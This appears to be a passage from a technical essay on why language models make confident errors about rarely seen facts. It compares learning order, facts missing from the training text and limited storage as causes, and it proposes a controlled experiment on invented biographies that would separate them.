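The two results concern different sets of questions. Kalai and colleagues weight each question by how often it appears in the source, and in the birthday example a fifth of the questions are about people who don't appear in the corpus. In the biography experiment, the unseen people never appear in the source, so questions about them have no weight. So the calibration term could be zero over the training population even if the model were overconfident about everyone outside it.

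In the birthday corpus, overconfidence about new people raises the loss. If a model gives one date a probability of 0.9 for every new person, its average loss on those people is 8.18 nats, compared with 5.90 for an even guess. If a fifth of the mentions are about new people, this overconfidence adds an average of 0.46 nats per mention, and gradient descent will reduce it. In the biography experiment, however, only about three of the 64,000 people had yet to appear after 5,000 of the 16,000 steps, so the remaining steps introduced almost no new names.

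If so, a steady supply of new names should make a model less overconfident. But when Zucchet and colleagues gradually enlarged the population during training, the model's confidence about unseen people hardly changed. This counts against the prediction, although the effect may depend on how often new names appear.

Limited memory is another reason for overconfidence. Theorem 7 assumes that the learner can tell which answers it has stored, but this takes extra memory. A compact table can return the right birthday for each of 28,000 names using little more than 8.5 bits per person, because it does not store the names. Given any other name, it returns an arbitrary date. Checking whether a name is one of the 28,000 takes extra bits, at the rate Guo and Li derive for recognizing facts. Training only on known people does not reward a model for using memory on this check.

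A miscalibrated model can make fewer errors than a calibrated one, but it doesn't always, as we saw with the model that always answers "3 July". The next table compares four models that have stored the 8,000 frequently named people. Everyone else counts as unknown, and "I don't know" is a valid reply.

| Answers about known people | Answers about unknown people | δ | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Actual error rate |
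|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | Even guess | 0 | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Right date | One date with probability 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.5% | 19.9% |
| Right date | "I don't know" | 0.20 | None | 0% |
| Right date with probability 0.5 | Even guess | 0.40 | None | 59.9% |

The overconfident model has nearly the same δ as the one that answers "I don't know", yet it makes as many errors as the calibrated model. The model in the last row gives known people's birthdays too little probability, and it has the worst calibration and the highest error rate of the four.

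### Where the predictions differ

The next table shows how each change should affect errors if only one of the causes were at work. It assumes that users ask about particular people.

| Change | Learning order | Missing facts | Limited storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| More passes through the same text | Fewer errors about people in the text | No change | Fewer errors until the model is full |
| More new text from the same source | Fewer errors as exposures add up | Fewer errors, but slowly if most facts are rare | More facts compete for the same room |
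| Frequent repetition of a few people | Shorter plateau, but less training on everyone else | No change | The repeated people take priority |
| A larger model | Plateau of similar length | No change | Fewer errors, with frequent facts stored first |
| Learning to say "I don't know" | Fewer guesses, even about people the model could still learn | Can remove all errors | Can remove errors if the model recognizes what it has stored |

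The Good–Turing estimate assumes independent draws, so it is valid only for the text before repetition. Ten passes through the birthday corpus give the frequently named people 100 exposures each and the others ten. If each exposure counted as new text, no one would appear exactly once and the singleton rate would be zero, yet the same people would still be missing from the corpus.

Removing duplicates distorts the count in the opposite direction. If the ten mentions of each frequently named person are copies of one page, removing the copies leaves 28,000 mentions and raises the singleton rate to 100 percent, but the missing mass of the original source is still about 20 percent. Each frequently named person also drops from ten exposures to one. Kalai and Vempala note that developers put significant effort into removing duplicates, so a singleton rate calculated from a cleaned corpus may be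 a poor guide to how often users will ask about missing facts.

Model size distinguishes the causes more clearly. Zucchet and colleagues found the same three phases in models with 44 million, 163 million and 400 million parameters, and concluded that the plateau's length depends more on the data than on model size. A larger model's extra storage helps only with facts the model has seen but had no room for. If an error about an arbitrary fact persists in much larger models trained for longer on the same text, the fact is probably missing from that text.

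But a larger model may recall more because it learns faster, even when both models have spare capacity. Chang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than a 1-billion-parameter model did. Training the smaller model for longer would show whether it had run out of capacity, since it should catch up only if it had some left.

Learned abstention reduces errors from all three causes, so a lower error rate after such training doesn't show which cause produced the errors. But it matters when the model learns to abstain. If it learned on the plateau to decline whenever its confidence was low, it would decline every question about a birthday, and would later have to unlearn this for each person whose birthday it learned. After it has stored the whole birthday corpus, it needs to decline only 19.6 percent of new questions. The missing-mass argument gives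 no reason to prefer one time over the other, because it doesn't describe the course of training.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Experiments often change several of these factors together. Miao and Kearns, for example, varied the singleton rate while keeping the number of training examples fixed, so a lower rate also meant more exposures per person on average. Either change could explain the shorter plateaus they observed. A cleaner experiment would vary exposures, singleton rate and model size independently.

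Researchers could start with 80,000 invented people, each with six attributes and ten biographies in different words. These people would appear in every version of the corpus. The three factors could then vary as follows:

- **Singleton rate.** Add 42,000, 200,000 or 800,000 people with one biography each, drawn from a much larger pool. This gives singleton rates of about 5, 20 and 50 percent. Neutral text without facts about people would bring all the versions to the same length.
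- **Exposures.** Train for 1, 10 or 100 passes, with new wording in each pass. The people with ten biographies then get 10, 100 or 1,000 exposures.
- **Model size.** Use models with 2 million, 10 million and 50 million parameters. The attributes of the 80,000 people contain about 4.7 million bits, so at 1 bit per parameter the smallest model is too small for them and the largest has ample room.

This makes 27 combinations. Zucchet and colleagues needed roughly three hours of computing time for a run with two million biographies, so even the runs with 100 passes should take only a week or two each.

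The researchers would test each model separately on the people with ten biographies, the people with one, and people from the pool who never appeared. For every question, they would record the probability the model assigns to each possible answer so that they could distinguish guesses based on population statistics from overconfident errors.

If the learning order causes an error, the model's loss on that person should start near the no-knowledge baseline and fall with more passes. If storage is the cause, errors should remain in the smallest model after 100 passes but disappear in the largest. In all 27 cases, the model should do no better than chance on people who never appeared in training. The share of new questions about these people should follow the singleton rate of the original draws, regardless of the number of passes or the size of the model.

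The singletons' effect on storage would show up in recall of the 80,000 people with ten biographies. These people appear in training the same number of times at every singleton rate, and the length of the text is also constant. If recall of their attributes falls as the rate rises, the additional singletons must be interfering with learning or taking up storage capacity.

The same runs could test whether overconfidence comes from a shortage of memory or from a lack of new names, by measuring how far the loss on people who never appeared in training rises above the baseline. A shortage of memory should raise this loss most in the smallest models. A lack of new names should raise it only slightly after one pass through a corpus with many singletons, and more with further passes, because those contain no one new.

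Finally, the researchers could fine-tune a copy of each model to say "I don't know" about half of the unseen people and to answer questions about some of the known ones, then test it on everyone else. If it declined questions about the remaining unseen people but still answered those about known people, it must have some usable signal that distinguishes the two groups. If it declined both equally often, it would have learned only to decline more often overall.
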